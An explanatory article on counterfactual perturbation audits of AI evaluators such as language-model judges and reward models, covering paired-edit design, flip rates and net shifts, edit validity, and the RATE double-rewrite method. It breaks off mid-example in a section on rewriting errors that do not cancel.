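# Counterfactual Perturbation Audits of AI Evaluators

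## What is a counterfactual perturbation audit?

A counterfactual perturbation audit tests an AI system that grades work by people or other AI systems. The auditor changes one feature of an item, such as the length of an answer, the confidence of its tone, or the name of its author, and has the system grade both versions. If the versions differ in nothing else, a consistent difference between the grades must come from that feature. One pair is rarely enough, because many systems give slightly different grades to the same text on different runs, and a feature may affect the grades of some items but not others.

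In machine learning, a perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input. "Counterfactual" refers to the question the change is meant to answer, such as what grade the same answer would have earned at twice the length.

### Evaluators and where their verdicts go

An evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or approves outputs. Audits mostly examine language-model judges and reward models. A language-model judge is a general language model that receives grading instructions along with the material to grade. A reward model is a narrower system that developers train on records of which responses people preferred, and it returns a single number for any prompt and response.

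Either kind can grade responses one at a time or compare two. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a software workbench for auditing judges, divides single grading into pass/fail verdicts and scores on a scale. In single grading, inserting an error into an answer should lower its score, unless the score is already at the bottom. In a comparison, the damaged answer may still be better than the other one, in which case the verdict should not change. Comparison also adds a variable, the order in which the two answers appear.

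The choice of format also affects training. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a method that builds training rewards from pairwise comparisons on each point of a grading rubric. Models trained this way averaged 63.02 across four benchmarks, compared with 57.86 when the same method used independent scores.

Benchmarks use evaluators' verdicts to rank models. On AlpacaEval, which Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, a language model compares a system's responses to 805 instructions with those of a reference system, and the system's result is the share of comparisons it wins. Developers also use verdicts to train models. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a judge graded responses against expert-written criteria, and its score was the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The judging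 for fifty training steps cost about $12. A quirk in a judge used for training does more damage than a quirk in one used for ranking, because training can push a model towards whatever the quirk rewards.

The third use is screening documents. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) applies language-model judges to résumés. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) reports on an undergraduate research programme where a model took over scoring from a team of human graders. A coordinator then drew up the shortlist from the model's output, so people still made the selection.

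### Why agreement with human labels can hide a flaw

Developers usually validate an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same items. This check is weak when the labels correlate with some surface feature, because an evaluator that relies only on that feature will also agree with them.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often surface form alone predicts which of two answers is labelled as better. Their simple predictors used only features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers with human votes, a surface-only predictor matched 67.4% of the votes, compared with 50% for random guessing. The voters may really have preferred longer answers, and Chen and colleagues could not distinguish that explanation from a defect in the labels. On RewardBench,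 a standard test for reward models, the rule "prefer the shorter response" was correct for 59.7% of pairs. RewardBench's designers had tried to neutralise length by keeping preferred responses from being the longer ones, which made being shorter a clue to the preferred response.

Percentages of agreement also look better than they are. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges through about 541,000 judgments and compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

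κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop, because with three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, the kappa formula lowers 0.85 to roughly 0.78. Much of the remaining drop is probably because the 85% figure excludes every comparison that the human voter called a tie.

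Checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts is no substitute for a perturbation audit, because a judge can be consistently biased. Norman and colleagues found that the small model Qwen 3 8B was among their most consistent judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet the share of wins it gave to the first-listed answer was 19 percentage points from an even split. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a judge of edited images, which reversed 60.9% of its decisions when the two candidates swapped places but only 10.5% when it saw the same pair again in the same order.

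A judge's accuracy does not predict how robust its scores are to edits that preserve meaning. Hassell and colleagues found that, of three judges tested on MT-Bench items, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the reference labels most often (about 59%) but also changed its score most often after such edits (about 12%). Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, had the lowest accuracy and the fewest changes. On the study's other two datasets, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its score least often.

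### Correlation and intervention

Patterns in an evaluator's past verdicts are not enough to show that it is flawed. Long answers may score higher than short ones even if the evaluator does not reward length, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a dataset contains short answers of 200 words with four relevant facts each, and long answers of 400 words with eight relevant facts each. One evaluator gives each answer 4 points plus half a point per relevant fact. Another gives 4 points plus one point per hundred words. We then add a copy of a short answer, padded to 400 words by restating its four facts.

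| Answer | Words | Facts | Score from fact counter | Score from word counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short original | 200 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Long original | 400 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Padded copy of the short answer | 400 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The evaluators are indistinguishable on the original answers because both give long answers two points more. More data of the same kind would not help, since longer answers in such data always contain more facts. The padded copy adds words but no facts, so the fact counter keeps the score at 6, while the word counter raises it to 8.

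Hu and colleagues ran a version of this test with a GPT-4 model from late 2023 as the judge. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones, as you would expect if the judge preferred length. But three copies of an answer pasted together won less than half of their comparisons with the original, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. They concluded that longer answers had won mainly because they contained more information. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the judge could have penalized the obvious repetition more than it rewarded the extra length.

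A weak correlation can also conceal a real effect. Norman and colleagues define verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, and it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. If the longer answers there also tended to stray from the question, a judge could reward the length, penalise the straying and show no correlation at all. Only an edit to the length would show whether this happened. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such an edit. Length and style were the strongest correlates of a gap between two judges' scores, yet compressing the texts changed the gap by only 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to +0.21).

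### The quantity an audit estimates

The target of an audit is an average: the score with the feature minus the score without it, everything else fixed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, write it for reward models in the notation of causal inference:

average effect = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

Here X is a prompt, Y(1) is a response that has the feature, Y(0) is the same response without it, and R is the score. E is the average over the audit distribution, which is the collection of prompts and responses on which the auditor tests the evaluator. The same definition applies to an evaluator that compares two responses, except that R is a relative preference.

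Searching past verdicts yields a different quantity, the average score of responses that happen to have the feature minus the average score of those that happen to lack it. Simple algebra relates the two:

observed gap = effect of the feature on the responses that have it + gap that would remain if those responses lost it

In the example above, the observed gap is 2 for both evaluators. For the fact counter it splits into 0 + 2, because trimming a long answer to 200 words while keeping its eight facts would leave its score at 8. For the word counter it splits into 2 + 0. The second term is the contribution of everything else correlated with the feature in the data. Reber and colleagues give the example of film reviews where the negative ones also contain more typing errors. Comparing negative with positive reviews would then show a large "effect" of sentiment even for a reward model that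 ignored sentiment and penalized typing errors.

The distinction changes results in practice. Reber and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses, then compared the scores that several leading reward models gave to each resulting pair, correcting for imperfect rewriting. Length had a much smaller effect than the naive comparison suggested, and they concluded that much of the reported length bias may be an artifact of how people had measured it.

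Adding a feature to responses that lack it can have a different average effect from removing it from responses that have it, so padding short answers and trimming long ones are separate experiments. Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. If an evaluator gives two extra points to half of the padded answers and takes two points from the other half, the average effect is zero.

### Where the design comes from

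Economists and sociologists faced the same problem when they studied discrimination. Surveys can show that workers from two groups fare differently even when they look equally qualified, but employers see much that surveys leave out, so the workers may not be equally qualified. Some researchers sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but the actors still differed in countless ways and knew the purpose of the study. Correspondence audits, which began in Britain around 1970, replace the actor with a written application.

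The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each résumé a distinctively White or distinctively African-American name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap of 3.2 percentage points can be attributed to them. A White name increased callbacks by as much as about eight more years of work experience did.

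The experiment also varied résumé quality, which ought to matter. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% under White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% under African-American names. An evaluator can therefore go wrong by reacting to an irrelevant feature or by failing to react to a relevant one, and current audits test for both.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, apply the design to language models that rate job applications, credit files and emergency patients. A language model that keeps no memory between requests can grade the same text twice with only the name changed, which is a clear advantage over testing employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not very well send an employer the same résumé twice under two names, so they relied on random assignment across different résumés.

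The other half of the method comes from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a procedure for testing language software using only its inputs and outputs. One type of test makes a change that should not affect the output. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not alter the sentiment that a program detects, yet a commercial program from Google failed 20.8% of such tests. Another type makes a change whose effect should have a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the detected sentiment more positive, but the same program failed 34.6% of such tests.

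An auditor can run these tests on unlabelled text because they require only an expectation about how two outputs should relate, not correct answers. They also exposed faults in commercial software that ordinary accuracy scores had missed. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies this approach to language-model judges. Paraphrasing or reformatting a response should not change its score, but rewriting it to violate the grading rubric should.

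### Three questions to put to an audit

An audit needs to check whether an edit changed only the feature being tested. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to ask whether the names on their résumés signalled social class as well as race, so they checked the callback rates against data on mothers' education. Changing only one feature is harder in prose. For example, padding an answer can make it repetitive, and removing its hedges can make it false.

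An audit that finds no effect may have had too small a sample to detect one. With 4,870 résumés, the 3.2-point gap had a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. With a tenth as many, the margin would have been nearly five points, and the same gap would have been indistinguishable from zero.

A developer who knows that auditors pad answers can train an evaluator on padded answers until it passes the audit. The evaluator may have learned to discount length in general, or only to recognise that style of padding. Even when an evaluator has had no such training, Hassell and colleagues treat a pass as evidence of reliability only under the conditions tested.

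## How is a paired test built and scored?

An audit compares two versions of an input, called a counterfactual pair. The feature the auditor means to change is the target feature. The auditor chooses this feature, decides how changing it should affect the verdict, makes the edit, and checks it. The auditor then has the evaluator grade each version several times, compares the grades, and tests whether the difference could be due to chance.

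### Choosing the feature and the expected verdict

Software testers call checks on how two outputs relate "metamorphic testing," as the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Audits of evaluators use both kinds of CheckList test described earlier. In an invariance test, the edit does not change quality, so the verdict should stay the same. In a sensitivity test, the edit changes quality, so the verdict should change too, usually in a direction the auditor states in advance.

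The same edit can serve either purpose, depending on what the evaluator grades. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) give the example of adding relevant detail to a text, which should lower its score for concision but raise its score for coverage if the text had left out something important. Chen and colleagues point out that changing two words can alter the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not, so the size of an edit doesn't show which purpose it serves. When Hassell and colleagues audited a judge with MAWILE, the software's planning model left length changes out of the invariance tests. The rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer might have deserved a better score.

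### Four places to intervene

MAWILE treats a verdict as the result of several components:

verdict = κ( M( P, R, x, y ) )

M is the judge model, P the prompt that tells it how to judge, and R the rubric. The evaluated system received the input x and produced the output y, and κ is the program that extracts a verdict from the judge's reply. An audit holds M and κ fixed and changes one of the other four. The built-in catalogue has 16 edits for invariance tests and 7 for sensitivity tests, including these:

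| Place | Edit that should not change the verdict | Edit that should lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt | Give the evaluator a different persona | None in the catalogue |
| Rubric | List the criteria in a different order | None in the catalogue |
| Evaluated system's input | Add typos or irrelevant context | Add a requirement that the existing answer does not meet |
| Evaluated system's output | Change the tone or the format | Insert a factual inconsistency |

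Some edits must change both the input and the output. If an auditor renames a person in a question but not in the answer, the judge may rightly mark the answer down for discussing the wrong person.

An audit that edits only the answers can miss the largest problem. In Hassell and colleagues' demonstration, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, reordering the rubric changed more scores than any other invariance edit. One item's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0, although the criteria and the answer were unchanged.

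### Four ways to make the edit

Auditors make edits by applying fixed rules, adding labels around unchanged text, asking a language model to rewrite the text, or changing it by hand. The methods that give the most control tend to cover the fewest features.

| Method | Control over what changes | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | High, because the same rule always makes the same kind of change | Limited to changes that a rule can describe |
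| Label or metadata | Highest, because the graded text stays identical | Good if the evaluator normally sees such labels |
| Rewriting by a language model | Low, because content and tone can change along with the feature | Good, because the result is fluent prose |
| Human editing | Fairly high, but it varies between editors | Potentially the best, but slow and expensive |

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, used fixed rules to add typing errors. Their program selected a set share of words, skipped very short ones, and in each of the rest replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, swapped two letters or deleted one. Anyone can reproduce such an edit exactly. But different rules can alter different shares of words at the same setting. At 30%, the typing-error rule altered 27% of words, while a rule that removed punctuation and capitals altered only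 16%.

Changing only a document's label avoids accidental changes to its text. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models grade the writing in four documents under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude.md" and "Document_from_Sergey.md". GPT-6.1 Sol gave scores that averaged 0.09 points lower, out of ten, when the filename named an AI system than when it named a human or was neutral. Gemini 4 Argon's scores averaged 0.20 points lower, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's averaged 0.12 points higher. The test was slightly less realistic because the service that relayed the requests dropped filenames, so Popov put them in the prompt. In a small check with one model and one document, uploading real files changed both the scores and the effect of the label.

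A label can also convey more than one piece of information. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes tests that put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer, which can suggest to the judge both the answer's source and its likely quality.

Many features, such as confidence or a scholarly tone, run through a whole text, so changing them usually requires a rewrite. In some tests in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a language model inserts plausible citations or academic vocabulary. The rewriting model can affect the results. When Hassell and colleagues replaced one rewriting model with another, the share of invariance edits that changed a verdict moved by 0.5 percentage points on average, but the share of damaged answers that the judges detected moved by 7.5 points. A sensitivity score therefore depends partly on how well the rewriting model damages answers. Auditors can separate the effect of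 the target feature from the side effects of rewriting by rewriting a text twice or by adding a placebo edit, which changes a similar amount of text but leaves the feature alone.

People often make the edits by correcting a model's draft. For the *Judge Reliability Harness*, GPT-4o tried to alter 16 records of AI agents at work so that each would violate a rubric. Human reviewers had to modify 14 of the results, mainly because the model's safety training interfered when it tried to write harmful behaviour.

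### Checking the edit

Ludwick and Hsiao distinguish three ways a pair can be invalid: the planned edit may not suit the criterion, the edited text may not contain the planned change, or the expected verdict may not apply to this particular text. A valid pair must pass a check for each, so if 90% of pairs passed the first check and 90% of the remaining pairs passed each later one, only 73% of all pairs would be valid.

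Edits can easily fail, as Chen and colleagues found when they asked a language model to pad scientific claims without changing their meaning. The model added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something that the evidence did not show, even though they look like filler. Human annotators found that 31 of 46 padded claims asserted more or less than the originals. Three revisions of the instructions did not solve the problem. A program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the number to 5 of 46. Even then, the annotators disagreed about whether more precise wording changes a claim, and Chen and colleagues dropped both their length edits.

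Edits meant to introduce flaws need the same scrutiny. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model edited research papers to make their reasoning unsound. Human checkers found that 90.2% of the edits succeeded and 79.4% were minimal. Since about one edit in ten did not make the reasoning unsound, a perfect reviewer would have appeared to miss about one flaw in ten.

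A language model can do the checking more cheaply, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the edit or the judge. Chen and colleagues therefore used three separate model families for writing, checking and judging, and had people decide whether the edit had changed the correct verdict.

### Grading each version several times

An evaluator's grades vary between runs, so a difference in a single comparison could come from that variation rather than from the edit. Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses its most probable next word, reduces this variation but does not remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this setting cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

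In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between identical runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. Popov used 152 runs for each combination of judge, document and filename to detect differences of a tenth of a point.

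MAWILE grades each unedited item repeatedly, takes the most common verdict or the average score as the baseline, and records how often the repeats disagree. In the demonstration, reordering the rubric changed 15.9% of verdicts, while repeating the grading without edits changed 4.0%, so ordinary variation explains only a small part of the effect. The gap was wider on Search Arena, a set of paired answers to questions that require a web search. There, Gemma 3 4B changed at most 0.4% of its verdicts on repeats, but about 14–16% after edits that preserved meaning.

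A judge that compares two answers also needs to see them in both orders. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that the order of the answers biased stronger judges less than weaker ones, but still biased them.

### Comparing the grades

Four measures cover most audits. For n pairs, where "up" and "down" count the verdicts that became more and less favourable:

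- mean difference = average of (score of edited version − score of original)
- flip rate = (up + down) / n
- net shift = (up − down) / n
- order-swapped win rate = average of the edited version's win rate when it comes first and its win rate when it comes second

The mean difference suits numerical scores, while flip rate and net shift suit verdicts such as pass and fail. The order-swapped win rate is for evaluators that compare the two versions directly. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the edited version a win rate of 100% when it came first and 0% when it came second. These average to 50%, which correctly indicates no preference between the versions.

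Suppose an auditor edits 200 answers to sound more confident, and a judge passes or fails the original and edited versions of each. The edit turns 18 fails into passes and 14 passes into fails. The flip rate is 32/200, or 16%, and the net shift toward passing is 4/200, or 2%.

If flips in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 14 would occur about 60% of the time, so there is no good evidence that confidence helps or hurts on average. But the verdict still changed for 32 answers, or about 16%. If judging the unedited answers again also changes about 16% of verdicts, the edit probably had little effect. If it changes only 1%, the edit matters, but whether it helps or hurts depends on the answer.

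Mean differences can hide the same kind of disagreement. Popov found that Gemini 4 Argon scored documents labelled "from Chen" 0.05 points lower on average than those labelled "from Sergey", but the difference was +0.24 for one document and −0.35 for another. A mean difference may also make a shift look smoother than it was. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one of the same three scores in 76% of its replies, so a small change in its average mostly means that it chose one of those scores more often.

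Ryu and colleagues' study of typing errors shows why an audit should report the direction in which verdicts change. Each of its 3,822 texts discussed two people and a question that might invite a stereotype, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. The judge decided whether the text leaned towards one person, which the study counts as biased, or towards neither. The baseline for each judge was its verdict on the clean text. The table gives the results with typing errors at the 30% setting.

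| Judge | Flip rate | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

The flip rate also includes cases where the judge switched from one person to the other. With Llama as the judge, typing errors raised the estimated share of the dataset that is biased from about 45% to about 51%. If Llama's flips had been evenly balanced, they would have mostly cancelled out. GPT-5.4's flips would barely have changed the estimate. No person checked that the damaged texts kept their meaning, although the rules never added or reordered words.

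To test whether verdicts flipped more often in one direction, Ryu and colleagues calculated how often a fair coin would produce such a lopsided split. For every judge except GPT-5.4, it would happen less than once in a thousand times. This calculation treats the texts as independent, but all 3,822 came from 42 questions with different names filled in. The team therefore repeated the test by question, using texts with a mixture of typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation. Llama's verdicts flipped from neutral to biased more often than the reverse in 41 of the 42 questions, and equally often in the other.

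### Why invariance tests need sensitivity tests

An evaluator that gives every answer a score of 5 passes every invariance test, with a flip rate of zero and no preference for length, confidence or famous authors. A sensitivity test shows that it is useless, because it also gives a 5 to an answer with a serious error.

Chen and colleagues describe an evaluator with a pair of numbers:

S = share of quality-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

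R = share of quality-changing edits after which the verdict changes

The constant evaluator has S = 1 and R = 0. An evaluator that changed its verdict after every edit would have S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging the two numbers would give both useless evaluators a score of 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report S and R separately.

They measured R and S for seven judges that decided whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. A judge can raise R by reacting to smaller differences, but this usually lowers S, so they compared the judges at settings where each had an S of at least 0.90. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim overreach. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1% of the overreaching edits. The judges most often missed edits that removed a hedge, such as turning "may improve"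 into "improves", and detected only 21.0% of these on average.

The rules for counting a change also affect the balance. In Hassell and colleagues' demonstration, a one-point change on a ten-point scale counted as no change in an invariance test, but any drop counted as a success in a sensitivity test. A judge whose scores randomly moved by a point would pass every invariance test and some of the sensitivity tests.

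Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a sensitivity test with much larger edits. They took medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by clinicians, and chose one criterion for each. Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then passed or failed each response. Both are small models by current standards. The 493 valid pairs came out as follows:

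| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the satisfying response and failed the violating one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Failed the satisfying response and passed the violating one | 88 | 17.8% |
| Gave both responses the same verdict | 219 | 44.4% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each response would get 25% in the first row, 25% in the second and 50% in the third, so this judge did only moderately better than chance. The flip rate of 55.6% is misleading because it includes 88 flips in the wrong direction. The net shift towards the correct verdict was 19.9%. Mistral-7B may have caused some of the errors, since a small model can fail to write a response that violates a medical criterion. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but did not report how many writing errors remained.

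They also kept the response fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for responses by one model and 32.2% for responses by another. These low rates are weaker evidence of a fault, because a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a response that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics". In most cases without a reversal, the judge failed the response both times.

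### Two test suites and their results

The *Judge Reliability Harness* uses paraphrases, reformatted responses and rewrites that reverse the correct label. It also makes responses longer or shorter, which should not change the score. Other tests repeat unedited items or create responses meant to deserve each score on a scale. A separate set edits the records of AI agents.

Its developers at the RAND Corporation tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude model on four benchmarks and found that no judge was reliable on all of them. On average, the judges detected 50% of reversed labels on FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety, and 63% on HarmBench, which covers harmful content. On the agent records, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 11 of 16 inserted violations, and the other three judges each detected 14.

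The developers also concluded that formatting disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does, but this conclusion needs caution. On Persuade, a set of student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges' scores matched the target labels for 35–53% of reformatted essays and 60% of paraphrased essays, but for only 37.5% of unedited repeats. The harness compares each score with the target label, not with the judge's own earlier score. If a judge gives an essay 4 both before and after reformatting, and the label is 3, the harness records a failure even though the formatting had no effect. Most tests also used only 10 to 16 items, so one item could move a judge's result by six to ten percentage points.

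A fixed set of edits suits some criteria better than others. Ludwick and Hsiao compared the harness with SANE, in which a language model designs new edits for each criterion. Across five criteria, SANE produced 108 distinct kinds of edit that fitted the criterion, while the harness produced seven. SANE also found faults in judges of professionalism and toxicity, where the harness found none. On faithfulness to a source, SANE's ranking of 11 judges correlated at 0.85 with a ranking based on human labels, compared with 0.10 for the harness.

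*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges in several languages without human labels. It uses fixed rules to damage a good reference answer by cutting off its ending, shuffling its sentences, altering its numbers, removing names, or padding it with repeated sentences. A judge then compares the reference with the damaged copy in both orders. KC assumes the reference is always better, which is safe for a wrong number but less so for shuffled sentences, since a list of tips may read just as well in another order.

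The main measures are:

- accuracy = share of verdicts, leaving out ties, that favour the reference
- position bias = reference's win rate when it comes first − its win rate when it comes second
- order consistency = share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders

KC tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on ten reference answers per language.

| Language | Accuracy | Position bias | Order consistency | Padded copy preferred |
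|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | +7 points | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | +9 points | 67% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | −4 points | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | −8 points | 48% | 17.5% |

The last column is based on 40 verdicts per language, so English and Hindi differ by 7 verdicts (3 against 10). KC also combines the measures into one reliability score and describes a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili, but the published scores, 0.714 and 0.550, are only 16.4 points apart, slightly less than the gap in plain accuracy. Order consistency is more informative. In Swahili, swapping the two answers changed the verdict on more than half of the pairs, yet the position bias was only 8 points, because the changes favoured the first answer almost as often as the second.

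## Does the score respond to the intended feature or to something else in the edit?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a judge rewards confidence, and changes "This probably fixes the bug" to "This fixes the bug". The new sentence sounds more confident, but it is also shorter and makes a stronger claim. If the score rises, any of these three changes could be the reason.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that every counterfactual edit to a text is what statisticians call a compound treatment, an intervention that delivers several changes at once. For example, an auditor who wants to vary a patient's gender in a medical question can swap the pronouns, change the first name or add the phrase "gender: female", and each option alters the text in other ways too. The audit therefore measures the effect of gender together with one way of writing it, so "the effect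 of gender" is not a single quantity.

As a simplified equation:

score difference = effect of the target feature + effect of off-target changes + random variation

Grading more pairs averages out the random variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of an off-target change that accompanies the feature every time. In that case, a larger audit only measures their combined effect more precisely.

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses a similar model to combine the scores of a panel of judges. It treats each score as the sum of a part due to quality, a part due to irrelevant features such as formatting, and noise. If a rewrite changes only the formatting, subtracting the original's score from the rewrite's removes the part due to quality and leaves the judge's reaction to formatting. This doesn't work if the rewrite also changes quality, so Shin and Sala discard rewrites that fail automatic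 checks. Their bound on the remaining error depends on the size of the rewrite's flaws relative to the judge's reaction, so the same flaws can cause a relatively larger error when the true effect is small.

One way to address this problem is to try several wordings and see whether the effect persists. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* did this for earlier tests of social bias, rewording their sentence templates by hand while keeping the meaning, and concluded that the measurements were unreliable. Two other methods try to correct the result from a single wording, one by rewriting each text twice and the other by comparing the edit with a placebo.

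### Rewriting each response twice

A language model that rewrites a response to change one feature usually tidies up the rest as well. RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues developed, deals with this in four steps:

1. Ask a language model to reverse the feature in a response and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to reverse the feature again in the result.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
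4. Average these differences over all responses.

The original response is only the starting material, and RATE never uses its score. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of response y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) for a rewrite that lacks it. With R as the score, the difference for one response is:

- if y has the feature: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks the feature: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

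Reber and colleagues tried this on a feature whose true effect is almost certainly zero, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel and left the others clean, so that a harmless feature came with a harmful one. GPT-4o did the rewriting, and an openly available reward model did the scoring. Here are two of the reviews, the first with errors in 30% of its words:

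| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewritten back | Effect using one rewrite | Effect using two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Begins with a consonant, no errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The first review opened with "It wsa great to see smoe of". GPT-4o removed the opening vowel by starting with "Great", but it also corrected the spelling. The original scored −7.6 and this rewrite scored −5.6, a difference of −2.0 that makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to begin with "It was great", the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two correctly spelled rewrites therefore shows no effect from the opening vowel.

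In the second review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" so that the phrase would begin with a vowel, then to "My ex-girlfriend" when it reversed the edit. Changing "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" is off-target, but the change appears in both texts that RATE compares.

The method is cheap. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

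Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions:

- **Direction does not matter.** The rewriter's off-target changes follow the same pattern whether it is adding the feature or removing it.
- **The effects add up.** Off-target changes raise or lower the score by an amount that does not depend on the feature.

The reasoning is short. Let A(1) and A(0) be the parts of the score that come from the feature, present or absent, and from things that rewriting never changes, such as the topic. Let e and e′ be the contributions of whatever the rewriter did change in each version. Then:

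difference = [A(1) + e] − [A(0) + e′] = [A(1) − A(0)] + [e − e′]

If e and e′ have the same average, the last bracket averages to zero and only the effect of the feature remains. If one of the two texts is an original, its contribution to the bracket comes from the author's typing errors and formatting, and we have no reason to expect these to match the rewriter's.

The rewriter's off-target changes can vary from one rewrite to the next, as long as each is equally likely whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature. The additivity assumption is harder to check. If a reward model rewards length only in well-formatted answers, RATE will measure the effect of length in text that GPT-4o has tidied, which may be larger than the effect in the text the reward model normally grades.

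In the vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues gradually raised the share of misspelled words. The estimates from the originals and from one rewrite both moved further below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. In another experiment, they replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small model that labels text as positive or negative, and measured the effect of length on its output. They used a series of datasets of about 9,000 film reviews each, ranging from one where long and short reviews were equally likely to be positive to one where all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. Because of this pattern, comparing the originals wrongly showed a large effect of length. The estimate from one rewrite was near zero but drifted downwards as the pattern strengthened, while the RATE estimate did not drift.

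A method that always returned zero would pass both experiments, so Reber and colleagues also measured the effect of helpfulness, which should raise a reward model's score. As they made the helpful answers in the data increasingly complex, RATE's estimate stayed roughly constant, while the estimate from comparing the original answers rose. Rewriting each answer once worked nearly as well as rewriting it twice.

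These are good tests of the mathematics, but they are easy cases for the method. GPT-4o corrects spelling in whichever direction it rewrites, and a misspelled word is equally bad after a vowel or a consonant, so the vowel experiment satisfies both assumptions almost by construction. It does not show how often the assumptions hold for features like length.

### When the errors do not cancel

A rewriter may make different mistakes when lengthening an answer than when shortening one. Suppose an evaluator ignores length, adds one point for each correct fact, and subtracts one for each error. Suppose also that the rewriter adds two facts whenever it lengthens an answer and removes any errors whenever it shortens one.

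| Version | Facts | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short original | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Lengthened | 6 | 1 | 5 |
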